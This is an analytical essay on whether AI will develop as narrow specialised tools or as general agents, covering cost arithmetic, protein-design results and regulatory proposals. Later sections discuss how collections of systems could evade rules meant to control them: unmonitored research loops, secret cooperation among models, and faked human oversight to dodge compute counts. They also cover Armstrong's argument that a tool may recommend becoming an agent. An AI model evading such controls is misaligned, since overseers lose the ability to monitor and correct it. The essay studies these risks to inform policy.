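Economists have studied a similar question about firms for decades, under the name "make or buy". A firm tends to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or if a contract with an outside supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy. A car maker might design its own engines, because each change to the engine affects the rest of the car, but buy tyres, because they come in standard sizes that are easy to specify in a contract.

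The same reasoning applies inside an AI system. A language model that needs to multiply two large numbers can work out the answer itself or call a calculator. The multiplication is easy to hand off because the calculator only takes in numbers and returns a number. Deciding which numbers to multiply depends on the rest of the problem, so the model should do that part itself.

Hanson used the history of firms to warn against expecting one giant system. Marx and Engels predicted that a monopolist would dominate each industry and that the monopolists would then merge. Many intellectuals found this plausible, but most scholars today don't think that unregulated firms would become huge. Hanson complained that writers on AI risk ignored this history, as well as people's record of underestimating how hard it is to build large programs without internal structure. He added that anyone worried about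 large AI firms should start with the policies that already favour large technology firms, such as regulations with fixed compliance costs and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

The analogy with firms fits the costs of buying better than the costs of making things in-house. Large firms suffer from layers of managers and from employees whose interests differ from the owners', but a neural network doesn't develop these problems when it learns another subject. Software is also expensive to develop and costs almost nothing to copy, which favours a few large suppliers more strongly than the economics of car factories does. But the costs of contracting have a close equivalent in AI, because someone has to divide the work among specialised systems, describe each part and check the results.

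Dividing a job into narrower tasks could slow it substantially. Hanson quotes another reader of Drexler's report, Peter McCluskey, who considered how people might divide the search for a cancer cure into narrower goals and check that each was acceptable. McCluskey thought the checking might delay a cure by hours or by months, compared with giving the whole job to one agent. He had no realistic example in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use a single agent, but he found this one close enough to be unsettling.

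### Barnett's trillion-dollar example

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in 2023 that foundation models had concentrated much of the work of building AI in one very large training run. He had taken Drexler's report to describe an economy in which developers trained a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that needed the least computing power. That was reasonable when training took little computing power. If adequate performance takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, repeating them for every task is extremely wasteful.

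In Barnett's hypothetical example, building a separate system costs $1 trillion per task, while a general system costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task.

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One general system, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

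The totals are equal for one task, and the general system is cheaper for more than one. Drexler had made a related point about self-driving cars. If N cars pool their experience, they gather it N times as fast, and each car bears only 1/N of the cost of learning from it. Drexler's argument spreads the cost over many copies doing the same job, whereas Barnett's spreads it over different jobs, which works only if what a system learns for one job helps with the others.

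The example also assumes that a system for one task costs as much as a system for all of them, which strongly favours the general system. Let F be the cost of the general system, a the cost of adapting it to a task, and T the cost of a separate system for one task. The general system is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds F/(T − a). With Barnett's figures, that number is 1. If a separate system cost $100 billion, the general one would need 11 tasks to be cheaper, and if it cost $10 billion, the general one would need more than 111. At $1 billion or less, cost alone would never justify building the general system.

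Real tasks probably differ this much. Playing chess requires no knowledge of anything else, so T is tiny and building a general model to do it saves no money. Drafting contracts as well as a good lawyer may require understanding most of what people write about, in which case building a system for it from scratch would cost nearly as much as building a general language model.

Barnett also concluded that automation would spread gradually, from the most profitable tasks to the least, if developers built each system separately. If they built a general system first, they would automate almost nothing until it was ready, and could then automate almost everything at a small extra cost per task. He called this one big "lump" of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted. He admitted that the change might be less sudden than his arithmetic implied, because models become more general gradually.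 He guessed that going from models barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks to models that could automate nearly everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation.

He also expected the market for foundation models to become very concentrated, since few firms could afford to train one.

### Illustration: a saving of a fifth of a cent

Barnett's example leaves out the cost of running a model. A large general model does a lot of computation to answer even a simple question, so he expected developers to adapt a model to a task and then shrink it as far as the task allowed. A translation system might need much less computing power than a system that ran a company, for which very general abilities would be worth the cost.

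Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialised version of a general model costs an extra $1 million to prepare but saves $0.002 per use. It pays for itself after 500 million uses ($1,000,000 / $0.002). A search engine could get there within days. A business with a million requests a day would need about 16 months, and one with 10,000 a day would need about 137 years.

The specialised version also has to pay for itself before something replaces it. If better models make it obsolete after a year, it needs almost 1.4 million uses a day to break even. If the general model costs $0.0022 per use and the specialised one $0.0002, halving the general model's price cuts the saving to $0.0009 per use and raises the break-even point to 1.1 billion uses. Cheaper preparation lowers the break-even point. At the original prices, a specialised version that cost only $1,000 extra to prepare would pay for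 itself after 500,000 uses.

Mistakes can matter more than either. If each mistake costs $2 to fix, one extra mistake per thousand uses would cancel the specialised version's whole saving, and one fewer would double it.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

The choice of whether to divide a system into parts also depends on performance. Shah expects end-to-end systems to replace modular ones as data and computing power grow, and to do so last for the hardest tasks.

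Suppose, using invented numbers, that an end-to-end system needs 10,000 examples to beat a modular one at reading handwriting, 10 million at describing photographs, and 10 billion at running a warehouse. Developers with 100 million examples of each task would use end-to-end systems for handwriting and photographs, and a modular one for the warehouse. By the time they had enough data for the warehouse, they would be attempting something harder, such as managing a whole supply chain, again starting with a modular design. The most ambitious systems would therefore always be modular, even though end-to-end systems eventually took over each task. Shah expected this pattern to continue until AI was slightly past human level, and made no prediction after that.

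His claim covers performance under conditions like those in the training data. He agreed with Drexler that structured systems adapt better to unfamiliar conditions, which makes them more robust and their parts easier to reuse. A warehouse whose stock and layout changed every week might therefore keep a modular system long after a more stable warehouse had replaced its own.

Drexler answered that most skills have little to do with one another. He expected few direct links between organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning, and thought this was a fact about the tasks themselves. If so, joining the systems that perform them would bring little benefit. Shah suspected that the links look sparse only because human minds are limited, but said he didn't know how to argue for this.

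A reader of their exchange suggested an experiment in which researchers would connect the internal layers of a network that plays a Mario video game to those of one that translates Greek, then continue training. If the processing for one task were useful for the other, training should strengthen the connections. Another reader doubted that developers had to choose between the two designs. A language service could supply a keyboard corrector, a text classifier and a translator, and learn from the errors of all three while remaining a separate component. Shah broadly agreed, though he still worried about opacity.

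Protein design has since provided a small test. Designers used to generate a protein's backbone, which determines its overall shape, with one model and choose its amino acids with another. NVIDIA acknowledges that this approach can give strong results, but its newer model generates the whole structure and the sequence together. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reports that this model produced more designs that worked in the laboratory than earlier models did. MIT's BoltzGen model similarly combines designing molecules with predicting their structure, and MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* reports that it matches the best systems at prediction.

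These results support Shah's prediction about integration, though the new models probably differ from the old ones in other ways too. They don't support a prediction about generality, because both models, though more integrated than their competitors, work only on molecules. Developers can merge all the steps of one job without merging that job with any other, so Shah could be right about most tasks even if a great many narrow systems remained.

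### Conditions that favour narrow systems

The arguments about bundles, running costs and integration suggest seven conditions under which narrow systems should do well.

| Condition | Why it favours a narrow system | What could remove the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Little transfer between tasks | Training on other subjects adds cost without improving results | The tasks turn out to have more in common than people thought |
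| High volume | Small savings per use repay the cost of preparation | A better general model arrives before they do |
| Separable work | Each part can proceed without knowledge of the whole | Decisions in one part start to affect the others |
| Simple interfaces | A client can specify the result and check it | Explaining the job takes longer than doing it |
| Private data | The owner can train on examples that nobody else has | A general model can read the same data when it needs them |
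| Strict liability | A fixed system with one job is easier to test and certify | A general model makes fewer mistakes |
| Scarce computing power | Small models do more work per chip | Training many separate systems uses up what they save |

Work that can be split into separate tasks often, but not always, has simple interfaces between those tasks. A publisher could give each chapter of a novel to a different translation system, since no chapter has to be finished before another is started. But the systems would have to handle the characters' manner of speaking and recurring jokes consistently, and recognise whether a word in chapter two foreshadows something in chapter thirty. A long list of instructions might cover some of this, but a single system that had read the whole book would not need one.

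Strict liability is the least reliable of the seven. A hospital that must pay for every wrong dose has good reason to want a system that does one thing and never changes, because it can test that system thoroughly, but it has even more reason to want the system that makes the fewest mistakes. If the most accurate system available were a general one, liability would push the hospital toward it unless regulators accepted only systems they could test exhaustively.

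Private data also give specialised systems less of an advantage than they once did. A bank's records were once useful for AI mainly as training data for the bank's own model. General models can now read long documents as part of a request, so the bank might get much of the benefit without training a model. It would still want its own model if the records were too large to include in a request, or if it didn't want them to leave its computers.

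High volume and scarce computing power are reasons to run a small, specialised model, but a developer can make one by shrinking a general model. Developers have a strong reason to build a system that was never general only if general training does not transfer to the task, or if the owner of private data has enough to train a capable system from scratch.

### Small models inside agents

Specialised models should have an advantage in agents built on language models, because much of the agents' work is repetitive. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that small models can do most of it. It defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds quickly enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

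An agent that books travel, for example, might call a language model dozens of times to extract a date from an email or fill in a form. Each call uses a tiny part of a large model's abilities. Serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion, according to the paper, and fine-tuning it takes only a few hours of processing on specialised chips. A small model trained to use a single output format may also be less likely to answer in the wrong one and break the program that called it.

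The paper describes how a company could make the switch:

1. Record the agent's calls to its large model, with the answers.
2. Remove private information, and collect between 10,000 and 100,000 examples.
3. Group similar calls to find tasks that recur.
4. Choose a small model for each task and fine-tune it on the examples, or train it to imitate the large model's answers.
5. Repeat as the agent's work changes.

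The paper also cites several small models that beat much larger ones, including one with 8 billion parameters that outperformed GPT-4o at calling tools. All of these models are now old, and most of the comparisons cover only a few abilities that suit agents. The argument depends only on a small model being good enough for particular jobs, and the comparisons show that it can be.

Its weakest point is about cost. A general model serves many kinds of customer, so its machines can stay busy all day, whereas the machines that run a specialised model may often stand idle. Suppose a small model is 20 times cheaper when both are equally busy. If its machines are in use 5% of the time and the general model's 50%, it is only twice as cheap. A company that runs its own models must also hire people to maintain them. The paper accepts this objection as valid and says "the jury is still out", but it predicts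 that better scheduling software and falling set-up costs will help.

The paper acknowledged that in 2025 developers were still building most agents on large general models. It attributed this to habit, a lack of publicity, benchmarks that reward breadth, and the $57 billion that the industry had invested in central computing infrastructure. A simpler explanation is that one general model spares a developer from choosing, training and maintaining ten small ones. That extra work is a cost of contracting in Hanson's sense, and for an agent with few users it would easily outweigh the saving on each call.

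### Routers and market shares

Companies can also combine the two with a router, a program that sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of this approach, favours using small models by default and large ones sparingly. The main limitations it lists include routing mistakes and a heavy reliance on automatic checks, which can hide errors in a model's reasoning.

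Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per request and a large one costs 20. A company that sends 90 out of 100 requests to the small model pays 290 units (90 × 1 + 10 × 20) instead of 2,000, a saving of about 85%. If the router sends 10 of the easy requests to the large model by mistake, the bill rises to 480. Sending a hard request to the small model by mistake is harder to notice, because it lowers the bill and someone has to spot the bad answer.

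Which kind of model dominates depends on whether market share is measured by usage or revenue. In this example, specialised models would handle 90% of the company's requests, but the large model would receive 69% of its spending (200 of 290 units).

Tomašev and colleagues expect routers to become more important than any single model. They argue that a leading general model costs too much for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. They add that custom models might still be slightly cheaper even if leading models became much cheaper. That is true of running costs, but a slight saving takes a long time to cover the cost of preparation. If it saved $0.0001 per use, the $1 million specialised version from the earlier illustration would need 10 billion uses to break even.

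The router tends to need breadth, because it must recognise what each request involves to decide which system should handle it, and some requests will be of kinds that nobody planned for. The Nvidia paper likewise suggests that a large model could direct an agent while small ones do the subordinate jobs. In such a system, a general model assigns the tasks and narrow models carry out most of them.

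### A general model designs proteins

Until recently, protein design looked like one of the fields where general systems were least likely to displace narrow ones. It has its own data, its results are easy to specify, and knowledge of history or law does not seem to help. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could design proteins using only reasoning and code.

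In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target molecules. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a well-known specialised model, reported 19%. The two figures come from different experiments, and success depends heavily on the target. In OpenAI's tests, 18 of the 35 successes were for one target and only one was for another, according to the Japanese site oaoage (*OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*, 2026).

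The general models did better in some of the computer tests.

| Computer test | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% (unreleased OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% (OpenAI model) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

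GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the first test, so the large lead on that test came from a model that customers can't use. The general models were weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, and oaoage notes that they may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

RFdiffusion is also no longer the best specialised model. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *生成式AI能从原子层面设计蛋白质*, describes its second successor, RFdiffusion3, which places individual atoms. It generates structures about ten times as fast as RFdiffusion2 and did better on 37 of 41 enzyme sites. NVIDIA reports laboratory success rates for Proteina-Complexa of 63.5% on one target and 40% to 50% on some others. A fair comparison would test the newest general and specialised models on the same targets in the same laboratory, and none of these results comes from such a test.

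General models have nevertheless come much closer to specialised ones than the first condition in the table would predict. The journalist Vladimir Gubailovsky describes another surprising result from the same month in *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками и уже бросили вызов*. Xinming Tu, who works at the biology company Phylo, asked general models to predict the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins. The newest Claude models beat specialised networks that were built for this task and trained on huge collections of protein sequences. It isn't clear whether the general models' broad knowledge helped or whether their training data simply included a great many protein sequences too.

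The laboratory experiment fits Hanson's comparison with firms better than it fits a contest between two kinds of model. GPT-6.2 made the part of the design that benefited from reasoning about the target, and specialised models did the parts with simple interfaces, such as turning a shape into a sequence. A similar division may suit whole projects. Someone has to decide which surface of the target to aim for, which tools to use, how strictly to filter the results and which designs to order. Early projects tested tens of thousands of designs to find a few that worked, but recent methods need only tens or hundreds, so the cost of each design matters less and good decisions matter more. A general model that made those decisions well would increase demand for specialised tools, because more people could use them.

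### Specialised products from general sources

Many specialised models began as general ones. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, a protein model, for work with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences. OpenAI started with a scaled-down GPT-4o to use what that model had already learned, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in *Accelerating life sciences research*, an online discussion. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes how it then trained the model on protein sequences enriched with information about their evolution and function.

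Small language models often derive from general ones too, even when the two share no parameters. One of the Nvidia paper's examples is a family of small reasoning models trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model. The paper's method for replacing a large model starts with recording what that model does. A company that followed it would have a cheap specialised model for each task, but would need the general model again whenever the tasks changed.

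Specialised products can therefore dominate everyday use while a few general models remain their source. By Barnett's arithmetic, it is cheaper to build one general model and adapt it, and for any job with enough customers, the savings in running costs then justify shrinking the adapted model. Hospitals, banks and factories might use thousands of narrow products, most of them derived from the models of a handful of companies. A flaw in one of those models can then reach many products.

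Barnett thought a developer that used a hundredth of the leader's training computation would have practically no market share. That seems too strong for simple jobs, where a small model that is good enough can win on price. It is more plausible for the hardest jobs and for the supply of models that others adapt.

Systems such as RFdiffusion and AlphaFold are the clearest exceptions, because developers trained them on molecular data without starting from a general language model. They show that a narrow system can support valuable products when the data are good and the result is easy to specify. A later general version may add little for some time. OpenAI's figures suggest that specialising can also add little. GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research that OpenAI announced in April 2026, scored 75.1% on a test of biological data analysis, against 73.2% for the general GPT-5.4.

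A thriving market for narrow products could speed up the development of general models by funding them, even if no customer wants a general model. Suppose a general model costs $10 billion to train, and no single use would justify the expense. If the makers of a hundred specialised products based on it each pay its developer $150 million, the developer receives $15 billion and can afford to train a larger model.

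## Proposals to keep AI narrow, and their cost

Commercial demand is unlikely to keep AI narrow, because customers who buy only narrow products can still end up paying for general models. The main proposals since 2024 include national laws restricting general systems, international agreements to limit them, and voluntary restraint by companies. The proposals restrict different properties, and a rule that stops a single general system may still allow a group of permitted systems to do AI research together.

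### Restricting a combination of properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the worst dangers come from AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can still be a tool that people control. He would make systems with all three very expensive for their developers by holding them strictly liable for any harm, even if nobody had been careless. All the companies involved would share the liability, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence.

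A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive. Aguirre calls a system narrow if its developers specifically designed and trained it for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. A passive system has very little ability to act without people, "even under modest modification". These definitions exclude many systems. A chatbot that only answers questions would not be passive if a programmer could turn it into an agent in an afternoon. A legal assistant adapted from a foundation model might not be narrow either, because the underlying model was trained on very broad data.

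Aguirre would also base licensing on how intelligent, general and autonomous a system is. AlphaFold is highly intelligent at its task but neither general nor autonomous, so its developers could train it freely and might need an approved safety case before release. A system strong in two of these properties would need registration, a safety case and independent audits. Aguirre would regulate especially risky uses more strictly, such as an expert virology system, even if the system were narrow and passive.

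He explicitly allows developers to join tools into larger systems and cites Drexler's services as a model. No component would be close to general intelligence, and only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. Like Drexler, he expects people to be able to monitor the connections between components.

Whether Aguirre's liability rules would stop a research loop depends on what a court counted as one system. A model that filters data, one that writes code and one that scores experiments could each qualify as narrow. Connected so that they run without people, they might have all three dangerous properties, at least within AI research. Aguirre also suggests forbidding AI that can autonomously improve itself, which addresses the problem more directly. But the ban would have to cover groups of systems that improve one another.

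### Restricting what people cannot control

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), MIT physicist Max Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. The definition doesn't mention breadth, and it includes self-driving cars and the military AI of the time. Tegmark wants countries to allow every tool that meets national safety standards, much as they allow approved drugs and aircraft. General AI would fail the standards until somebody worked out how to control it. For systems that might escape control, the standards would apply to development as well as sale.

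He expects countries to adopt such standards out of self-interest. The United States and China would each protect themselves from their own companies first, then have reason to press other countries to follow. This plan needs no treaty at the start, but it assumes both governments would consider the danger greater than the advantage of getting ahead.

Tegmark wants numerical guarantees like those for nuclear reactors, whose estimated risk of a meltdown must be below 0.0001% a year. Such a standard would be very demanding for one AI system but would not limit the total risk from many systems.

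A regulator would also have to test systems as people assemble them. Tegmark points out that the most capable AI systems are already hybrids, in which a language model uses memory, databases and other programs, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. A regulator that approved the parts of a research loop separately could approve the whole loop without noticing. His definition would exclude an uncontrollable loop, but someone would first have to discover that the loop was uncontrollable.

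Microsoft has adopted a similar aim as company policy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), proposed systems that tend to be specific to one domain and have limited autonomy. He argued that a series of such systems would be easier to contain and align than one unlimited superintelligence. His main example was MAI-DxO, which correctly diagnosed 85% of very difficult published medical cases, while doctors diagnosed about 20% at most. MAI-DxO performs a narrow task, but it does so by directing general language models through a diagnosis. Another example, an AI companion that helps people learn, work and feel supported, spans several domains.

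*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (Axios, 2025) treated the same announcement as a sign that the company intended to catch up in the race to build general AI. Both accounts could be true. Suleyman acknowledged a collective action problem, because developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

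Microsoft's leaders were still stressing control in late 2026. Satya Nadella wanted superintelligence to remain under human control and businesses to have more control over AI models (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). In the same month, Suleyman said that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). By December, he expected models to exceed human performance no later than 2028 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). Microsoft's policy binds only Microsoft, and the 2025 essay sets no limit on how many domain-specific systems the company may connect.

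### Keeping breadth and removing agency

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, would keep AI general but remove its agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. He founded the nonprofit LawZero the same year to develop it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate each theory's probability. The other would use those theories to answer questions. Neither would choose actions in pursuit of a goal.

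Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one implies that releasing a modified bacterium is harmless and the other that it has a 20% chance of destroying crops. Scientist AI should weigh both theories and report a 10% risk. Bengio and colleagues hope to use such estimates to restrain other systems. If an AI agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

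The design aims to explain the world rather than imitate people, because people have goals and a system that imitates them can become an agent again. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern recalls taking this danger more seriously after seeing GPT-3 play the part of agents, although its developers had trained it only to predict text.

A general AI scientist without goals would still work very well as part of a research loop. Someone could ask it which experiment would teach them most about training better AI, have ordinary software run the experiment, give it the results and ask again. The design cannot prevent this because the loop is outside the model. Its developers would have to restrict access, or persuade people to let a second copy of the model block dangerous steps. A rule based on this proposal would have to test the autonomy of the whole loop, because the model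 alone would pass.

A tool that answers honestly might also recommend building an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the available resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be smarter than anyone else involved. For many goals, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent, or to follow its advice so closely that it had the same influence as one.

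One reader replied that a tool told to do something limited and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that never stops. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, even if carrying out the plan would create such an agent. His argument is persuasive for a system that searches for the most effective plan of any kind. It is weaker for Scientist AI when people ask only for the probability of a particular event, because the answer contains no plan.

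### Restricting computing power and research

Aguirre would back up his liability rules with limits on computing power. No one could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train an AI system, or more than 10²⁰ operations a second to run one. No one had reached the training limit when he wrote. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so they could build enforcement into the hardware. For example, a chip might need regular permission to keep working, and the authorities could stop a system by withholding that permission.

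These limits would hardly affect many narrow systems. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-4. But the limits would become weaker as algorithms improved. He cites evidence that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after two and a half years developers could build systems within the limit that would once have needed ten times as much computation. He would let an international agency lower the limits in response.

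His method of counting computation matters more for collections of AI systems than his limits do. The count for an AI output includes every computation that could have changed it, such as the training of other models that wrote the training data for the model that produced it. A small model that learned from a large one therefore has the large one's total included in its own. The count goes back through the chain of systems to the point where a person significantly changed the input.

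Suppose a collection trains 1,000 trial models, using 10²⁴ operations for each, and keeps the best. If software chooses the best model, all the trials count and the total reaches the limit of 10²⁷. If a person discards the others, only the 10²⁴ operations used to train the best model count. This rule gives companies a strong reason to keep people in AI research, but also a reason to pretend that people are making decisions when software is. An inspector would find it hard to tell whether a researcher had judged the trials or only approved the software's choice.

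The limit on running speed would allow a very large research effort. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, uses a rough estimate that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, one system could do the work of 100,000 brains within the limit. Even if AI needed ten times as much computation as a brain, the limit would allow 10,000 automated researchers to work around the clock.

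The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticised, published a much stricter plan in November 2025. Its report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and monitor smaller ones. People could keep using existing AI that the coalition considered safe.

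MIRI's draft protects narrow systems mainly because most of them are small. It also allows exceptions for safe fields such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Some narrow systems would need an exception. For example, the protein model ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Before granting an exception, the coalition would need to test whether a model is narrow as well as count the operations used to train it, since a large general model could also be useful in medicine.

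MIRI's agreement addresses the research loop most directly, because it would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training. Even a collection of narrow systems would break the rules by doing that research. But research is harder to observe than chips, because a small group could test a new training method on a modest number of processors and describe the work as ordinary software development.

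The MIRI researchers thought their plan would be sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but could become less effective as AI advanced. They acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist. By late 2026, governments had adopted neither the agreement they proposed nor Aguirre's limits, and general models had become much better at AI research. A ban on new training runs would now leave models in circulation that are more capable researchers than those a ban would have left a year earlier. Keep the Future Human, the campaign based on Aguirre's essay, has since announced a second essay in which he argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their owners.

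### What a rule would have to measure

| What the rule measures | What it catches | How a research loop could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of each model | One general model | Divide the research among narrow models |
| Training computation of each model | Very large training runs | Use existing models, smaller ones or better algorithms |
| Autonomy of each model | A model that acts alone | Let ordinary software pass answers from one tool to the next |
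| Computation across connected systems | A long chain without people | Add people who approve everything, or hide the connections |
| The research itself | Any group of systems improving AI | Work on a small scale or under another description |

The first three measures are the easiest to apply, because a regulator can examine one product from one company. They are also the least useful against a collection of systems used together. If one company sells a service that filters data, a second sells one that writes code, and a third sells one that runs experiments, a customer could join the three in a loop that none of the sellers knew about and that more thorough testing of each service would not reveal.

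A rule against such loops would have to apply to whoever joins the systems. It might cover any arrangement in which AI systems choose changes to their own or one another's successors, regardless of how many models are involved or who owns them, and limit the number of rounds between human reviews. Such a rule would also cover some ordinary engineering, since AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of the models it relies on. Regulators would need to distinguish a 1% cut in training time that people approve from hundreds of successive changes that nobody examines.

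They would also need records of the connections. Aguirre suggests chips that can communicate only with approved partners, which would limit the size of companies' training clusters. This works because training a large model requires extremely fast connections between chips. But finished models can cooperate by exchanging a few pages of text over an ordinary internet connection, so hardware controls could prevent a secret training run much more reliably than secret cooperation among models. The problem would be worst for patchwork AGI, because an open network has no single owner who could be required to keep the records.

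### Why tools might lose to agents

Even well-designed rules will be hard to maintain if breaking them brings a large advantage. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agent AIs are more useful than tool AIs and can become more intelligent.

Agents are more useful than systems that only give advice, because people mostly want results. A traveller wants to reach a destination, and directions are only a substitute. People who must carry out or approve each step also slow the system down, by Amdahl's law, and may eventually make its results worse. In "advanced chess", people played with the help of chess programs. At first the players chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move.

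The less familiar argument, about intelligence, is that many ways of learning work better if the learner can choose what to do next. Suppose a drug begins to work at some unknown dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and each experiment tests one dose. Finding that dose to within about a milligram would take on the order of a thousand experiments at random doses, but only about ten if a system chose each dose to halve the remaining range.

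An AI can also learn some skills better by acting than by studying records. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, but became superhuman only after it played against itself and discovered positions that the human games did not contain. A robot arm that moved at random might never grip an object, so a record of its movements would teach a tool AI very little about gripping. An agent can try its best attempt so far, see what happens and improve on it. Gwern adds that a network can also benefit from choosing which part of an input to examine, how long to work on a problem, or which examples to learn from.

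Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose only to answer questions, as a tool does, so every strategy available to a tool is also available to an agent. However strategies are scored, the agent's best score is therefore at least as high as the tool's. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and must benefit for long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring.

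The proof is correct but shows less than it seems to. The larger set also contains worse strategies, so by the same reasoning the minimum of V over A is at most the minimum over T, and the worst agent is at least as bad as the worst tool. Someone mainly concerned about catastrophe will care about this at least as much as about the original result. The proof also doesn't show which strategy training will find.

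A second reply is that most of the choices in the argument about intelligence are harmless. A network that decides which words in a sentence to examine, or which photographs to study next, does not need power over the outside world. AlphaGo's experiments affected only a Go board. Developers could let a system make such choices during training and then release it as a tool, as Drexler recommends. But a system can learn some subjects well only through experiments in the real world, and Gwern argues that there is no firm boundary between a program and its surroundings. Even Google Maps changes the traffic it predicts, because drivers follow its directions.

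Gwern cites Drexler's report for the opposite conclusion, that specialised tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Developments since 2019 have mostly supported Gwern's view, as companies have trained language models to act as agents and customers have adopted them. But the economic argument depends on the law. An agent that earns $10 million more than a tool is a poor investment if it also adds $20 million in expected liability. Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of disaster could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

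### An economy of tools and an economy of agents

The RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma has estimated how strong that pressure might be by comparing two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. Both begin with the same population, capital and technology. In Tool World, AI helps people but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can run as many copies as their computing power allows.

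Output in Agent World follows this equation:

Y = K^α [A(H + ωN)]^(1−α)

- Y is output and K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines.
- A is the level of technology.
- H is the number of human workers and N the number of AI agents.
- ω (omega) is the work one agent does compared with one person, from 1 to 10.
- α (alpha) is capital's share of output, set at 0.35.

Tool World uses the same equation without the agents, so its labour force consists only of people. The difference is similar in research. Suppose an economy has a million human researchers. If tools make each one 50% more productive, it has the equivalent of 1.5 million, and this number can grow only as fast as the human research workforce. If it instead adds 10 million agents, each twice as productive as a person, it has the equivalent of 21 million and can add more by buying chips.

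Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions about how well AI works, how much computing power it needs and how much society invests in it.

| | No further effect from AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 its economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few extreme runs raise that average considerably. At the median growth rates, 4.6% and 2.0%, it would be only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. In roughly 2% of runs, Tool World grew slightly faster, because the agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

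Part of the result follows from the model's design. Sytsma ties Tool World to the growth of the human population, which slows from 0.7% to 0.5% a year, and lets tools raise researchers' productivity only by a fixed proportion. Agent World removes this limit. The model therefore shows how much the limit could matter, but gives little evidence that tools would face it. Tools that kept improving could raise human productivity repeatedly.

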